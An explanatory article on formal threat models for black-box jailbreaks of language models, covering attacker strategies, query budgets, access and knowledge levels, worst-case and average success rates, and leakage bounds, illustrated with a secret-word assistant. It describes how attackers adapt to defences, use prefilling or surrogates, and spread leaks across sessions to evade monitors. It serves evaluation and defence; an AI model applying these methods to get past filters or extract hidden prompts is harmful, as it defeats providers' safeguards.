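# Formal threat models for black-box jailbreak attacks on language models

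## What a jailbreak threat model describes

A jailbreak is an input, or series of inputs, that gets a language model to produce output its provider has forbidden. A jailbreak threat model, ideally written before testing starts, describes who the attacker is, which system they target, what means they use, and what counts as success. Without one, a claim such as "the attack works 65% of the time" has no definite meaning, because the figure depends on how many tries the attacker had, which safeguards were running, and who decided that an output broke the rules.

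### The system around the model

Most people use large language models that a provider runs on its own computers. A customer's program sends text to the model over the internet through an application programming interface (API) and receives the text that the model generates in reply. A chat website works in much the same way, except that the user types into a web page. The customer has no direct access to the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine its behaviour.

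Providers use several safeguards to limit misuse of a model. Before release, the provider trains the model to refuse some requests. At run time, the provider usually adds a system prompt, a set of instructions placed before the user's text and normally hidden from the user. Filters, often language models themselves, check the user's input before it reaches the model, or the reply before it reaches the user. Anthropic runs such filters, which it calls safety classifiers, alongside its model Claude Fable 5 to detect and block dangerous cybersecurity uses. Providers can also apply safeguards to user accounts. The US standards agency NIST (2025), in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, lists activity logs, identity checks, bans and query limits among the available measures.

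The target of a jailbreak is the deployed system, meaning the model together with everything the provider puts around it, and an attacker has to get through all of it at once. *DoubtProbe* (2026), which proposes a defence that inspects prompts, notes that a hostile input must pass the filter and still carry enough of the original request for the model to act on it. A disguise that gets past the filter may also hide the request from the model. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, expect systems with such guardrails to hold up better than bare models. The eight systems they tested all had openly downloadable weights, and a result for one of them is weak evidence about a commercial service that adds filters to the same model.

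A provider lists what it forbids in a usage policy, a public document that customers accept when they sign up. These policies tend to be broad. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, cite OpenAI's policy, which refers to outputs that "harm others", as an example of how general the definitions have become. Evaluators who want firmer definitions use their own written standard. Maple and colleagues, working for the industry consortium MLCommons, judge every response against the rules it maintains for its ordinary safety benchmark.

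### What counts as a jailbreak

NIST defines a jailbreak as a direct prompting attack intended to get around restrictions on a model's output, where "direct" means that the attacker is the system's user. According to Kumari's news article *Explained*, Microsoft defines a jailbreak more broadly, as any technique that makes an AI system's safeguards fail, with consequences that depend on what those safeguards were meant to prevent.

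Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of attacks and defences, put the idea into symbols. Let M be the model and P_harm a request that M would normally refuse. The attacker applies some transformation T to the request and sends the result:

P_j = T(P_harm), R = M(P_j)

The jailbreak succeeds if Judge(R, P_harm) = true, meaning the response R fulfils the intent of the original request P_harm. The judge compares R with P_harm rather than with the transformed prompt P_j, because the transformation may have made the original wording unrecognizable.

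This definition assumes that the system refuses the plain request, which is often false. Maple and colleagues sent each test request in its original form and in transformed versions. Averaged over all systems, 11.08% of responses to the original requests were unsafe, compared with 18.65% under attack. The rate without any jailbreak was therefore more than half the rate under attack. A report that counts every policy violation as a successful jailbreak overstates the attack's effectiveness.

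Indirect prompt injection and model extraction also work through text, but they are distinct from jailbreaks. In indirect prompt injection, a third party plants instructions in a web page or document that the model will read, often harming the user, whose data leaks or whose task goes wrong. In model extraction, someone with query access uses the model's outputs to work out its architecture or parameters, and the provider loses confidential property.

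### Threat models in computer security

Security engineers call a system secure only against a particular attacker. A threat model specifies the asset worth protecting, the attacker's goal, the access the attacker starts with, the resources they can use, and the event that counts as a break.

In a threat model for a bank's login page, the assets are the money and records behind the page. The attacker wants to enter a stranger's account, reaches the page over the open internet like everyone else, and has perhaps ten guesses before the account locks. A break is a login by anyone other than the customer. A reasonably unusual password is enough to stop this attacker. But an attacker with a stolen copy of the bank's password database can test passwords on their own computer, so the lock no longer limits their guesses, even though the login page hasn't changed.

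NIST similarly classifies attacks on AI systems by the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge. Knowledge ranges from white-box, where the attacker knows everything about the system, including the weights, to black-box, where they know little or nothing and can only send queries. An outsider using an API is normally at the black-box end.

### Why the standard for image classifiers does not carry over

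Research on attacks against machine learning is older than chatbots, and for years it had a much tidier threat model. An image classifier f receives a picture x whose correct label is y. The attacker may add a disturbance δ to the picture, provided that no pixel value changes by more than a small amount ε, and wins if the label changes:

f(x + δ) ≠ y, subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

A common choice is ε = 8/255, which lets an attacker change each pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 255, by at most 8. This is too small a change to make a person mistake a cat in the picture for anything else. Any label other than "cat" is therefore an error, and a program can count the errors. Two papers that report accuracy at 8/255 on the same test pictures have measured the same thing.

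The bound served only to keep the correct label fixed. If an attacker replaces a photograph of a cat with one of a dog, the correct label changes too, and a classifier that answers "dog" has made no error. Rando and colleagues argue that jailbreaking has no counterpart to this constraint, because the safety property does not depend on the input. Instructions for a weapon are forbidden whatever the user typed. Since there is no original meaning to preserve, researchers almost always let the attacker send any text.

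The old standard's test of success also doesn't work for language models. A classifier outputs one label from a fixed list, but a language model writes free text, and a request may have thousands of acceptable answers, many acceptable refusals and many replies that are partly both. Someone therefore has to read the output and decide whether the attack succeeded. Even harmful text is not always a success for the attacker. Rando and colleagues give the example of a user who supplies a harmful passage and asks the model to repeat it, which reveals no meaningful vulnerability.

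The pixel bound allowed researchers to compare results, but resistance to small disturbances was at best necessary for a robust classifier, not sufficient. Rando and colleagues describe even this toy problem as largely unsolved. A jailbreak threat model needs a different basis for comparison because it cannot usefully limit how far an input strays from some starting point. It can limit how many inputs the attacker sends, what they see in return and what they know beforehand.

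### An assistant with a secret word

In a harmless example, a provider runs an assistant that answers everyday questions. Its system prompt contains a secret word, and the policy is never to reveal it. This set-up follows Gandalf, an online game in which players try to get a password out of a language model. A threat model for this assistant must state five things.

1. The deployed system, S, is the model, the system prompt with the word in it, and an output filter that blocks any reply containing the word. The model's version and the date of the test belong here as well, since providers update their models without announcement.
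2. The attacker, A, is an ordinary account holder who wants to learn the word. They write a message, read the reply or the notice that the filter has blocked it, and choose the next message accordingly.
3. The limits on that attacker are a budget N of, say, 20 messages from one account, no sight of the weights or the system prompt, and no prior knowledge of the word.
4. The violation, V, is a reply that discloses the word. Whether that covers the word spelled backwards, or a clue that leaves only one candidate, is for the threat model to settle in advance.
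5. The defender's objective is to make it unlikely that the attacker obtains the word within the limits, while the assistant goes on answering ordinary questions. If the secret word is "river", a filter that blocks it everywhere will ruin a good many geography lessons.

The last item is the easiest to leave out, but the problem is trivial without it, because a useless assistant that refuses every message would never reveal its secret.

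NIST would classify this example as a privacy attack, because it leaks hidden text from the model's context, and would reserve "jailbreak" for attacks that enable misuse. The two kinds of attack differ in what the provider loses, but the five parts are the same for both. The example is realistic, because companies treat their system prompts as trade secrets, and NIST cites research in which a small fixed set of queries recovered more than 60% of the prompts for certain combinations of model and dataset.

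Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan (2024), in *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem*, studied a rule similar to the secret word, under which an output was unsafe if and only if it contained the word "purple". This definition left no room for dispute, so every failure had to come from how the defence enforced it. They trained three small open models until the defence succeeded on 100% of a test set of ordinary questions that invited the word. They then ran an automated search for strings of characters that would make the models produce the word when added to a question, and the success rate fell to 3.5% or less. Further training against such strings restored it to 100% on new strings of the same kind. A new search against the retrained models reduced it to 8.7% for one model and 0% for another.

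Kim and colleagues gave their attacker full knowledge of the weights, so these figures do not describe an attacker working through an API. They do show that a success rate means little by itself. Under an exact definition of a violation, the retrained models were either perfectly safe or almost wholly unsafe, depending on whether the attacker had accounted for the latest round of training.

### Forty per cent and sixty-five per cent

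Suppose one report gives a success rate of 40% for its attack, and another gives 65% for a different attack. What must a reader know before calling the second attack better?

A comparison of two attacks depends first on whether both faced the same system. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, the research organisation FAR.AI ran the same attacks under the same conditions against four frontier models. It found hundreds of reliable jailbreaks against the two weakest models and none against the two strongest. A 25-point gap between two attacks could easily come from the choice of target.

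A threat model should also state the attacker's budget, because the label "black-box" does not specify it. The black-box attacker of Maple and colleagues sends a single prompt and sees a single response. The black-box attacker in the survey by Xu and colleagues may first practice on a substitute model, and uses refusals to revise the prompt and try again. If every try had the same independent chance of success, an attack that succeeded 40% of the time within ten tries would succeed 64% of the time within twenty, even though the attack itself had not improved.

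The reports may also differ in the forbidden requests they used and in how they counted a success. Maple and colleagues name both differences among the reasons why published success rates are hard to compare across benchmarks. How each system treated its ordinary users matters too, because an attack that succeeds only 40% of the time against an assistant that refuses nearly everything may be stronger than one with a higher success rate against a more permissive assistant.

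## Defining the attacker as a strategy that chooses inputs in sequence

Someone trying to get the secret word chooses each message based on the earlier replies, so the definition treats an attacker as a rule for choosing the next input. A single jailbreak prompt is the simplest such rule, one that always gives the same input.

### One run, step by step

The attacker starts with a goal g, here to learn the secret word, and a budget of N inputs. Before step t they hold a history h_t, which lists the inputs they have sent and what they saw after each one:

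h_t = (x_1, o_1, x_2, o_2, …, x_{t−1}, o_{t−1})

The history is empty at the first step. Every step then goes as follows.

1. The attacker strategy A picks the next input from the goal and the history: x_t = A(g, h_t).
2. The deployed system S produces an output y_t. This output is random, because a language model normally samples each token (a word or piece of a word) from a probability distribution.
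3. The attacker sees an observation o_t, which may be less than y_t.
4. The violation test V examines what the system has released. If V = 1, the run ends in success. Otherwise x_t and o_t join the history, and the attacker goes on to the next step unless they have used up all N inputs.

The output and the observation need separate symbols because the filter can make them differ. If the model writes a reply containing "river" and the filter blocks it, y_t is the blocked reply and o_t is the notice that appears in its place. V must be applied to what the system released, because applying it to the blocked reply would count every success of the filter as a break. The notice may still help the attacker, who learns that the last message came close. *Gandalf the Red* (Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues, 2025), a study built on the password game, likewise lets its black-box attacker see either the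 model's response or a refusal message. The attacker can also win without knowing it. An assistant with an email account could send the word to a stranger and show the attacker nothing, which would still be a violation.

The violation probability of strategy A against system S is

p(A, S, N) = P(V_t = 1 for some t ≤ N)

where V_t is the result of the test at step t. Chance enters through the system's sampling and through any random choices in the strategy, since an attacker who has a second language model write the messages will send different ones in each run. It also enters through the goal, which an evaluator draws from a goal distribution. Averaging over goals can hide a good deal. A violation probability of 50% may describe an attack that always works on half the goals, or one that works half the time on every goal.

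The randomness of y_t matters because one recorded refusal is weak evidence of what the system would do if given the same input again. *Refusal Is Not Robustness* (2026) notes that two models may both refuse a request, and so get the same attack success rate, while assigning very different probabilities to harmful replies they did not produce. In one of its examples, the harmful continuations had a combined probability of 0.28, but greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token, did not reveal them.

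Even for one fixed prompt, nobody can in general compute the violation probability exactly, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^1000 possible replies of 200 tokens. An evaluator can sample replies, but *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that harmful outputs from a safety-trained model are so rare that sampling typically gives a lower bound of zero on this probability. Its method steers the model's choice of tokens towards harmful replies, which gives a higher bound that is still valid. An outsider who only sends text to an API normally can't steer token choice in this way.

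*SoK: Intent-Oriented Systematization of Multi-Turn LLM Jailbreaks* (Li, Wulianghai and colleagues, 2026) sets out a similar loop for attackers who may run several conversations at once. The attack succeeds at the first turn where a judge's score reaches a fixed threshold. In that paper N is the number of turns, while here it is the number of inputs. A turn can include one input in each conversation, so an attacker with ten turns and five parallel conversations may send 50 inputs.

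### Familiar attacks as special cases

The attacker's history carries over from one conversation to the next, but the model's context, which is the text it processes when it replies, is cleared when the user opens a new conversation. Common kinds of attack differ mostly in what the history and the context contain.

| Attack | The attacker's history | The model's context before the next input |
|---|---|---|
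| One fixed prompt | Empty, since N = 1 | System prompt |
| Fixed list of prompts, each in a new conversation | Earlier prompts and replies, all of which A ignores | System prompt |
| Repeated sampling of one prompt | The same prompt many times, with varying replies; A ignores them | System prompt |
| Multi-turn conversation | All earlier messages and observations | System prompt and the conversation so far |
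| Series of fresh conversations | All earlier messages and observations, from every conversation | System prompt and the current conversation only |
| Search for a universal prompt | Results of candidate prompts on many practice requests | System prompt and the current trial |

Many papers define jailbreaking through the single fixed prompt. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *SELFDEFEND*, a paper about a defence, write the attacker's objective as

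sup_P Pr_{R ∼ LLM(P)} [JUDGE(R, G) = True]

This is the highest probability, over all possible prompts P, that a random response R fulfils the harmful goal G according to the judge. (The supremum, "sup", is the maximum, or the value that the probabilities approach if none of them attains it.) The formula doesn't count the prompts tried during the search for P. Under the sequential definition, an attacker who tries 500 prompts to find a good one has used 500 inputs, and the budget should include them if the attacker found the prompt by querying the target.

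An attacker using a fixed list of prompts could write every message before the first reply arrives. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) complain that evaluations of defences now commonly reuse prompts that worked on earlier models. Such a test is easy to run and repeat, but it only measures how well a defence resists an attacker who learns nothing from a refusal.

In repeated sampling, the attacker sends the same query many times and relies on randomness in the system's replies. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) defines a query's elicitation probability as the chance that one reply to it shows a given behaviour, and found many queries for which this probability was above zero but below 0.01. A test that sends each of these queries once will usually miss the behaviour, but an attacker who can send the same query a thousand times may elicit it.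 Repetition would not help if the system always returned the same reply to the same input.

In a multi-turn conversation, earlier exchanges affect both the attacker, who has read them, and the model, which has them in its context. *MT-JailBench* (2026), a benchmark for such attacks, notes that the attacker doesn't need every reply to be harmful, since early turns may only prepare for a later one. Starting a new conversation clears the model's context, including any earlier refusals, while the attacker keeps what they learned. But a provider that keeps a record for each account, or treats several conversations as one session, can still carry suspicion from one conversation to the next, in which case the output y_t also depends on that record.

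The search for a universal prompt needs a different definition of success. Suppose a provider runs a hundred assistants, each with its own secret word, and the attacker wants one message that works on most of them. The attacker can practise on some assistants, revising the message after each trial. They then send the final message to assistants they didn't practise on, and succeed if at least a stated share of these reveal their secret words. A violation during practice doesn't end the run, but the practice inputs still count towards the budget.

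### The worst case over a class of attackers

The violation probability belongs to one attacker and one system. A provider who wants to call the system secure has to say something about attackers it has never met. Let 𝒜 be a class of strategies, for instance every strategy open to an outsider with one account and 20 messages. The worst case over this class is

w(S) = sup_{A ∈ 𝒜} p(A, S, N)

Every strategy in the class satisfies p(A, S, N) ≤ w(S), so the success rate of any one attack is a lower bound on the worst case. If an attack obtains the secret word in 30% of runs, the worst case is at least 30%, subject to sampling error. If it fails in all 500 runs, the evaluator knows that this attack rarely works, but another strategy in the class may succeed every time.

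Kim and colleagues put the same relation in terms of the defence. They let D* be the set of unsafe outputs and L(x) the response to prompt x, and define the Defense Success Rate under an attack A that generates prompts as

DSR = P_{x ∼ A}[L(x) ∉ D*]

Under their definition, a defence must succeed against all attacks, so its success rate against any one of them is an upper bound on its strength. One of their experiments with the word "purple" shows how loose this bound can be. They added a step in which ChatGPT rephrased each question before it reached the model, and the defence's success rate was close to 100% against their automated search for character strings. They then broke the defence with an attack that took the rephrasing into account.

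This also happens beyond toy problems and small models. Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 published defences. The original evaluations of most of these defences found attack success rates near zero, but adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

The class 𝒜 should generally contain only strategies that somebody could arrive at with the stated knowledge and resources. A supremum over all strategies is too strict a standard. It would include a strategy that opens with whatever prompt works best against this particular system, even if nobody has any means of finding that prompt. It would also include one that has the secret word "river" built in and only asks the assistant to confirm it. In the secret-word example, an evaluator can guard against this second strategy by drawing the word at random after the attacker has settled on a strategy. Nasr and colleagues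 explain that cryptographers similarly restrict the attacker, typically defining security over all attackers who satisfy a computational assumption, such as a limit on how fast the running time grows with the size of the problem.

An attacker who may hold a conversation may also send one prompt and stop, so the worst case over conversations is at least as high as the worst case over single prompts with the same goals. Measured success rates need not follow this order. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), a comparison by the technology company Cisco, tested 15 closed models that were available by spring 2026, using 2,006 single prompts per model and 6,986 multi-turn attacks in all. Single-turn success rates ranged from 2.19% to 64.91%, and multi-turn rates from 7.89% to 88.30%. The rate for GPT-5.4 rose from 2.74% with single prompts to 24.68% in conversation, and the rate for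 Gemini 3 Pro rose from 18.10% to 73.35%. But the rate for Amazon's Nova Lite fell from 63.61% to 28.87%, and the rates for the two other Nova models also fell.

Being able to hold a conversation can't have made the attacker weaker against Nova Lite, since they could have opened with one of the single prompts that worked. Cisco's two tests used different attackers with different material, and neither set of attacks included the other. The conversation results still matter to a provider choosing between models, because a ranking by single prompts would have missed the large rise in attack success against Gemini 3 Pro.

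These percentages need some caution because Conley and Chang tested base models without system prompts or content filters, and they deliberately included prompts with high success rates. Their multi-turn figure is the share of attacks that succeeded, and each conversation contained about 4.8 attacks on average. The probability of at least one success in a conversation could be higher, and it is closer to the violation probability defined above.

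To show that the worst case is low, a defender needs a proof that covers the whole class. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that such exact proofs are still hard to scale to modern models. It also defines the worst case over inputs in a specified neighbourhood of a natural example, so its definition doesn't cover an attacker who can enter any input.

Conversations make proofs harder still. Suppose a proof guarantees that each reply is safe with probability at least 0.99, whatever came before. Over 50 turns, the guaranteed probability that every reply is safe falls to 0.99^50, or about 0.61, even if the system is much safer. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) tries to slow this decay. It groups the states of a conversation into modes, bounds the safety of turns within a mode and of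 moves between modes, and then looks for the worst path through them. On six models, measured safety was higher than the certified bounds. This is consistent with valid bounds, but tests against chosen attacks cannot confirm that the bounds hold for every attacker.

### The average over a population of attackers

A provider may have a more modest question, such as how many of next month's attackers will succeed. For this it can replace the supremum with an average over a distribution D of attackers:

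w̄(S) = E_{A ∼ D}[p(A, S, N)]

An evaluator can estimate this number from a sample and attach a margin of error, but cannot do so for the worst case. *BEAVER* (2025) does this with prompts in place of attackers. It defines a model's distributional risk as the probability that a prompt drawn from a stated distribution is risky. In its privacy test, a prompt counted as risky if the model would output an email address from a leaked set with probability above 10%. From 300 prompts per task, it concluded with 95% confidence that at least 42% of the adversarial contexts were risky for each of five models. The five intervals overlapped, so the test could not show which model leaked least.

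The average risk can be low even when a few inputs account for most of it. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) therefore estimates the probability that the worst of n queries will exceed some level of risk. If one query in a thousand exceeds that level, there is about a 63% chance that at least one of a thousand independently drawn queries will. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* makes similar forecasts from the upper end of the distribution of elicitation probabilities. The 99th percentile roughly indicates the worst query among 100, and the 99.99th percentile the worst among 10,000. This lets a provider extrapolate from a small test to a large deployment, as long as the queries in both come from the same population.

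Attackers are a difficult population to measure because they respond to the defence. If one player finds a message that reveals the secret word and posts it online, thousands of mediocre attackers can soon succeed with it, though the system hasn't changed. Pfister and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem by writing the distribution of attacker sessions with the defence as a subscript. Sessions collected against last year's filter may be a poor sample of what people will try against this year's.

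Which view to use depends on how much harm one successful attack does. For a shop's assistant that occasionally gives away a discount code, the average is the useful figure, because losses grow with the number of successful attackers and the shop can budget for them. If a single answer could do serious and irreversible harm, the provider has to consider the best attacker in the class, and should treat the result of its strongest test as a lower bound on what that attacker can achieve.

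### Violations that no single reply contains

V has to take the whole transcript, meaning everything the system has released to the attacker up to step t, because the attacker can learn the secret word from several replies even if no single reply discloses it. Suppose the word is one of a thousand candidates, and each reply rules out most of those that remain. After several replies, only the secret word is left. The evaluation function in *MT-JailBench* accordingly accepts either one response or a conversation history.

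The transcript may also extend over several sessions. Li and colleagues distinguish the judge, who scores an output assembled from the attacker's full history, from the provider's monitor, which may have access to only one turn or session. Such a monitor cannot detect a violation spread across sessions unless the provider links them. The threat model should therefore specify how much of the transcript V evaluates and how much the defences can access.

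Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, give a formal account of answers that are harmless one by one. They distinguish two kinds of adversary. A security adversary wants an output from a forbidden set, and either gets one or doesn't. An inferential adversary wants to become more confident of a forbidden answer, by whatever replies will help. Let p_0(a) be the attacker's belief in answer a before the exchange, p_h(a) their belief after it, and F the set of forbidden answers. The leakage is

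Leakage = Σ_{a ∈ F} p_h(a) · log [p_h(a) / p_0(a)]

An attacker who starts with a thousand equally likely words and narrows them down to two has a belief of 0.5 in the right one. With natural logarithms, the leakage is 0.5 × log 500, or about 3.1. If the attacker becomes certain of the word, the leakage is log 1000, or about 6.9. Because the logarithm is multiplied by p_h(a), leakage depends on the attacker's final confidence as well as on how many times it has grown. A rise from 0.1 to 0.9 and a rise from 0.001 to 0.009 are both ninefold, but the first produces a hundred times as much leakage. The measure doesn't count what the attacker already knew, so a model that repeats a harmful passage supplied by the user leaks nothing.

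A defence satisfies the matching worst-case guarantee if the expected leakage over k interactions is at most ε for every prior belief in a stated collection and every choice of k inputs. Glukhov and colleagues prove that if the expected leakage from each interaction is at most ε, the total over k interactions is at most kε plus a term for the dependence between replies, which vanishes under certain assumptions. Their result covers defences that do not use earlier exchanges, because an attacker can always open a new conversation.

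Allowing more messages therefore means a stricter leakage limit on each reply, which makes the assistant less useful to ordinary users. One defence that meets the guarantee returns the model's real answer with some probability and an empty reply otherwise. That probability is the per-reply limit ε divided by the largest expected leakage from any one answer, capped at 1. Suppose the provider of the secret-word assistant will tolerate a total leakage of 0.69, a tenth of the maximum, over 20 messages. Each reply may then leak about 0.035. If a single answer could reveal the whole word, the assistant may answer only one message in 200 on average. A user who gets no value from empty replies keeps 0.5% of the original utility.

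Nobody would run such an assistant, and a more selective defence could do better. Glukhov and colleagues therefore prove a second bound, which applies to every defence that limits each interaction's leakage to ε. An honest user can gain at most the sum of ε, a term for how far their question differs from the forbidden one, and a term for what they learn from the reply about permitted answers. A student asking about the tributaries of the Danube may lose little, since the question has almost nothing to do with the secret. The bound is restrictive when an honest user and an attacker, such as a toxicologist and a poisoner, might want to know the same thing.

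To apply either result, a provider has to specify what attackers already believe, which it cannot observe. In a multiple-choice test, the probabilities that an attacking model assigns to the options can stand in for its beliefs. Open-ended requests have no such list, so an evaluator who wants a transcript-level V must judge how much the replies together reveal.

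## Stating the attacker's access, knowledge and budget

A threat model specifies the attacker's access (what they can send and see), knowledge (what they know about the system before they start) and budget. These limits define the class of attackers over which the worst case is taken.

### What the attacker can send and see

A visitor to a chat website writes messages and reads replies. A developer who calls the same model through an API can often do more.

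Many APIs let the customer, usually a business building its own assistant, write the system prompt. An attacker who writes it can remove any safeguard that consists of instructions in the prompt, leaving only the model's training and the provider's filters. (The secret-word assistant can't face such an attacker, because whoever writes its system prompt already knows the word.) An API may also take the earlier turns of a conversation from the customer's program, which lets the attacker invent replies that the model never gave. Some APIs also allow prefilling, in which the customer supplies the opening words of the model's next reply and the model continues from them. Xu and colleagues exclude prefilling and fine-tuning from their threat model so that their tests measure the model's own behaviour rather than outside manipulation. This restriction is sensible for a survey of models, but a provider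 whose API accepts prefilled replies needs results for an attacker who uses them.

Sampling settings also matter. The best known is temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses each token. An attacker who repeats one prompt at a high temperature gets more varied replies, including rare ones. If the provider fixes the temperature, the threat model should state its value.

Other kinds of access affect only what the attacker observes. Some APIs return the probabilities the model assigned to the tokens it wrote and to the most likely alternatives. An attacker who receives a refusal can use these probabilities to estimate how close the model came to answering. Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer, and a service that displays this text may reveal why the model refused.

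*DoubtProbe* specifies that the attacker sees only the final outcome. The target model starts writing while the defence examines the prompt, but the system holds the text back until the defence has decided. If a service instead displays a reply word by word and withdraws it halfway, the violation test must include the part already shown.

The label "black-box" doesn't specify the attacker's access, knowledge or budget. *SoK: Taxonomy and Evaluation of Prompt Security in Large Language Models* (Hong, Feng et al., 2025) calls an attacker who sees token probabilities or confidence scores "gray-box". Xu and colleagues define black-box access as use of the input-output API, which doesn't specify whether token probabilities returned by the API count. A threat model is clearer if it lists each kind of access separately.

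### What the attacker knows about the defence

Reš, Kaška and colleagues (2026), in *AlcaTRAz*, propose a defence that inserts punctuation marks into the user's prompt before the model reads it, to break up the wording that jailbreaks depend on. They distinguish three levels of attacker:

- A defence-unaware attacker writes jailbreaks for the bare model and doesn't know that the system has a defence.
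- A defence-aware attacker knows that something acts on the prompts, but not the exact rule.
- A rule-aware attacker knows the rule and can optimise an attack against the whole defended system.

A defence-unaware attacker asks the secret-word assistant for the word. A defence-aware attacker expects a filter and tries various indirect requests. A rule-aware attacker knows that the filter checks only for the exact word, and needs only one reply that discloses the word in another form.

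Reš and colleagues tested their defence on 33 open-weight models with 22 types of attack. On their scale from 0 (no answer) to 10 (full compliance with the malicious request), the most common score fell from 10 without the defence to 2 with it. The average score for answers to harmless questions fell only from 8.62 to 8.35. But the attack prompts were fixed in advance, so the experiments tested the defence only against the defence-unaware attacker, as the researchers state in the paper. They describe the defence-aware attacker as realistic but didn't test the defence against one, and they claim no robustness against a rule-aware attacker.

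The fall from 10 to 2 therefore applies to attackers who reuse jailbreaks written for undefended models. The defence is likely to do worse at the other levels, because the rule always changes a given prompt in the same way, so an attacker who knows it can work out what the model will receive. They can then test prompts on their own copy of an open-weight model without sending any to the provider. The paper includes a drawing of a learned rule, so anyone attacking a service that used this rule unchanged could become rule-aware by reading the paper. Nobody knows how much this would help against AlcaTRAz, but knowing the defence was enough for Nasr and colleagues to break most of the 12 defences they attacked.

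Under Kerckhoffs's principle, cryptographers usually assume that the attacker knows everything about a system except a secret key. A provider can replace a leaked key much faster than a leaked design. Many jailbreak defences have nothing that works like a key, and attackers can learn about a defence's hidden rule by watching what it blocks. A provider should therefore want test results for an attacker who knows the rule, even if it never publishes the rule.

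Knowledge of the model also matters, because an attacker may practise on a surrogate, a model that stands in for the target. If a service runs a well-known open-weight model, the surrogate may be almost identical to the target. The threat model should specify whether the attacker has such a surrogate and whether practice on it counts towards the budget.

Researchers use "adaptive" in two senses. Reš and colleagues use it for an attacker who knows the defence's rule. *Bits Leaked per Query* (Kaneko and Baldwin, 2025) uses it for one who updates each query in response to the model's replies. An attacker who uses a fixed list of prompts written to exploit a known filter is therefore adaptive only in the first sense, while one who probes an unknown filter by trial and error is adaptive only in the second.

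### Units of budget

The number of inputs is a natural unit for the budget because the provider can count and limit inputs. But a player can ask the assistant about 50 candidate words in a single input, so the budget must also limit the tokens per input.

Token counts also distinguish attacks that use the same number of messages. In a conversation, the model processes all the earlier text again at every turn. If each turn adds 500 tokens, the model processes 105,000 tokens over a 20-turn conversation, compared with 10,000 for 20 separate messages of the same length.

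The attacker's own computation may not show up in either count. An attacker could search for a week on a surrogate model and then send the target one prompt. Xu and colleagues capture part of this computation with a measure they call attack overhead, which records the total tokens used by the target and any helper models and, separately, the elapsed time. Hong and colleagues warn that the query counts in their own logs may include calls to a helper model or a judge, so 60 queries could mean 60 messages to the target, or 20 rounds that each involved the target, a helper and a judge.

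Time and the number of accounts limit different strategies. An attacker with a fixed list of prompts can send them all at once from many accounts, but one who needs each reply before writing the next prompt has to wait. If each account can send 20 prompts a day, sending 1,000 takes one account 50 days or 50 accounts one day, unless the provider links or blocks the accounts. A threat model can express all of these limits in money, but only if it also states the prices.

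A budget should be a cap set before the test. Xu and colleagues measure overhead afterwards, which shows how much an attack used but not what it would have achieved with twice the budget.

### How much a reply is worth

Two attackers with the same budget can have very different chances of success if the system gives one of them more feedback. Suppose exactly one of 1,024 possible inputs triggers a violation, and each is equally likely to be that one. An attacker who learns only whether each input worked has to try them one by one, which takes about 512 tries on average.

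Now suppose the attacker can ask whether the trigger lies in a particular group of inputs, and always gets a truthful yes or no. Each question covers half of the remaining candidates, so the first answer reduces the 1,024 candidates to 512 and the second reduces them to 256. Ten answers leave only the trigger, because 2^10 = 1,024. The attacker then submits the trigger as the eleventh input, which causes the violation.

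With a budget of 20 inputs, the blind attacker succeeds with probability 20/1,024, or about 2%. The attacker who gets answers always succeeds, even though the same input triggers the violation in both cases.

Information theory measures the difference in bits. An answer that halves a set of equally likely candidates carries one bit. For the blind attacker, the first try succeeds with probability p = 1/1,024, and the expected information from its result is

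−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) ≈ 0.011 bits

This is about a ninetieth of what a halving question gives. It also doesn't account for the chance that a system will refuse or give a misleading answer.

Real systems fall somewhere between these extremes. If every failed attempt produces the same refusal, the attacker learns little more than that the attempt failed. A risk score in the filter's notice lets the attacker tell whether a change brought them closer to success. But no API lets an attacker halve the possibilities exactly with each query, and the attacker may not be able to find inputs that divide them evenly.

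### The bound on queries

Kaneko and Baldwin try to turn this idea into a general law. They write T for the property the attacker wants to learn, which may be a hidden text or a flag for success, and Z for everything the attacker observes after one query. The mutual information I(Z;T) measures, in bits, how much an observation of Z reduces the attacker's uncertainty about T on average. The symbol ε is the probability of failure that the attacker will tolerate, so ε = 0.01 describes someone who wants to succeed 99% of the time. Their main theorem is

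N_min(ε) ≥ log₂(1/ε) / I_max

Here N_min(ε) is the smallest number of queries that brings the probability of failure down to ε, and I_max is the most information that any single query can yield. The bound is meant to give the number of queries below which even the best attacker cannot reach ε. It doesn't guarantee that a particular attacker will succeed with that many. Attackers may choose each query in response to earlier replies. For a target with two equally likely values, the paper also describes a strategy whose expected number of queries grows in the same way.

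According to the formula, doubling the information in each reply halves the number of queries, while lowering the failure tolerance ε from 0.01 to 0.0001 only doubles it. By contrast, the paper estimates that a system that leaks almost nothing takes roughly 1/ε queries, so the same change in ε would multiply the number by a hundred.

The theorem assumes that T is fixed from the start and that each reply depends only on T, the query and fresh randomness. A hidden system prompt fits these assumptions well, but a jailbreak fits them less well, because whether a reply is harmful changes from one prompt to the next, and the attacker wants to cause a harmful reply rather than learn a fact. The toy case avoids this problem by defining T as the one input that works.

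The exact formula is also wrong in some simple cases. Suppose T is the answer to a yes-or-no question and the system reveals it outright. One query is enough for any ε, but with ε = 0.01 and one bit per reply the formula gives a minimum of seven. The formula can also fail when replies are noisy. If each reply is independently right with probability 0.75, it carries about 0.19 bits, and the formula gives a minimum of 36 queries. But the majority answer among 19 replies is already wrong less than 1% of the time. With noisy, independent replies, the number of queries does grow in proportion to log(1/ε), but the formula doesn't reliably give the exact number.

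The 1/ε figure has weaker support because it appears without a proof in the paper's introduction, and the abstract describes the cost as quadratic. Blind search in the toy case follows neither rule, since it needs (1 − ε) × 1,024 tries, or 1,014 for ε = 0.01.

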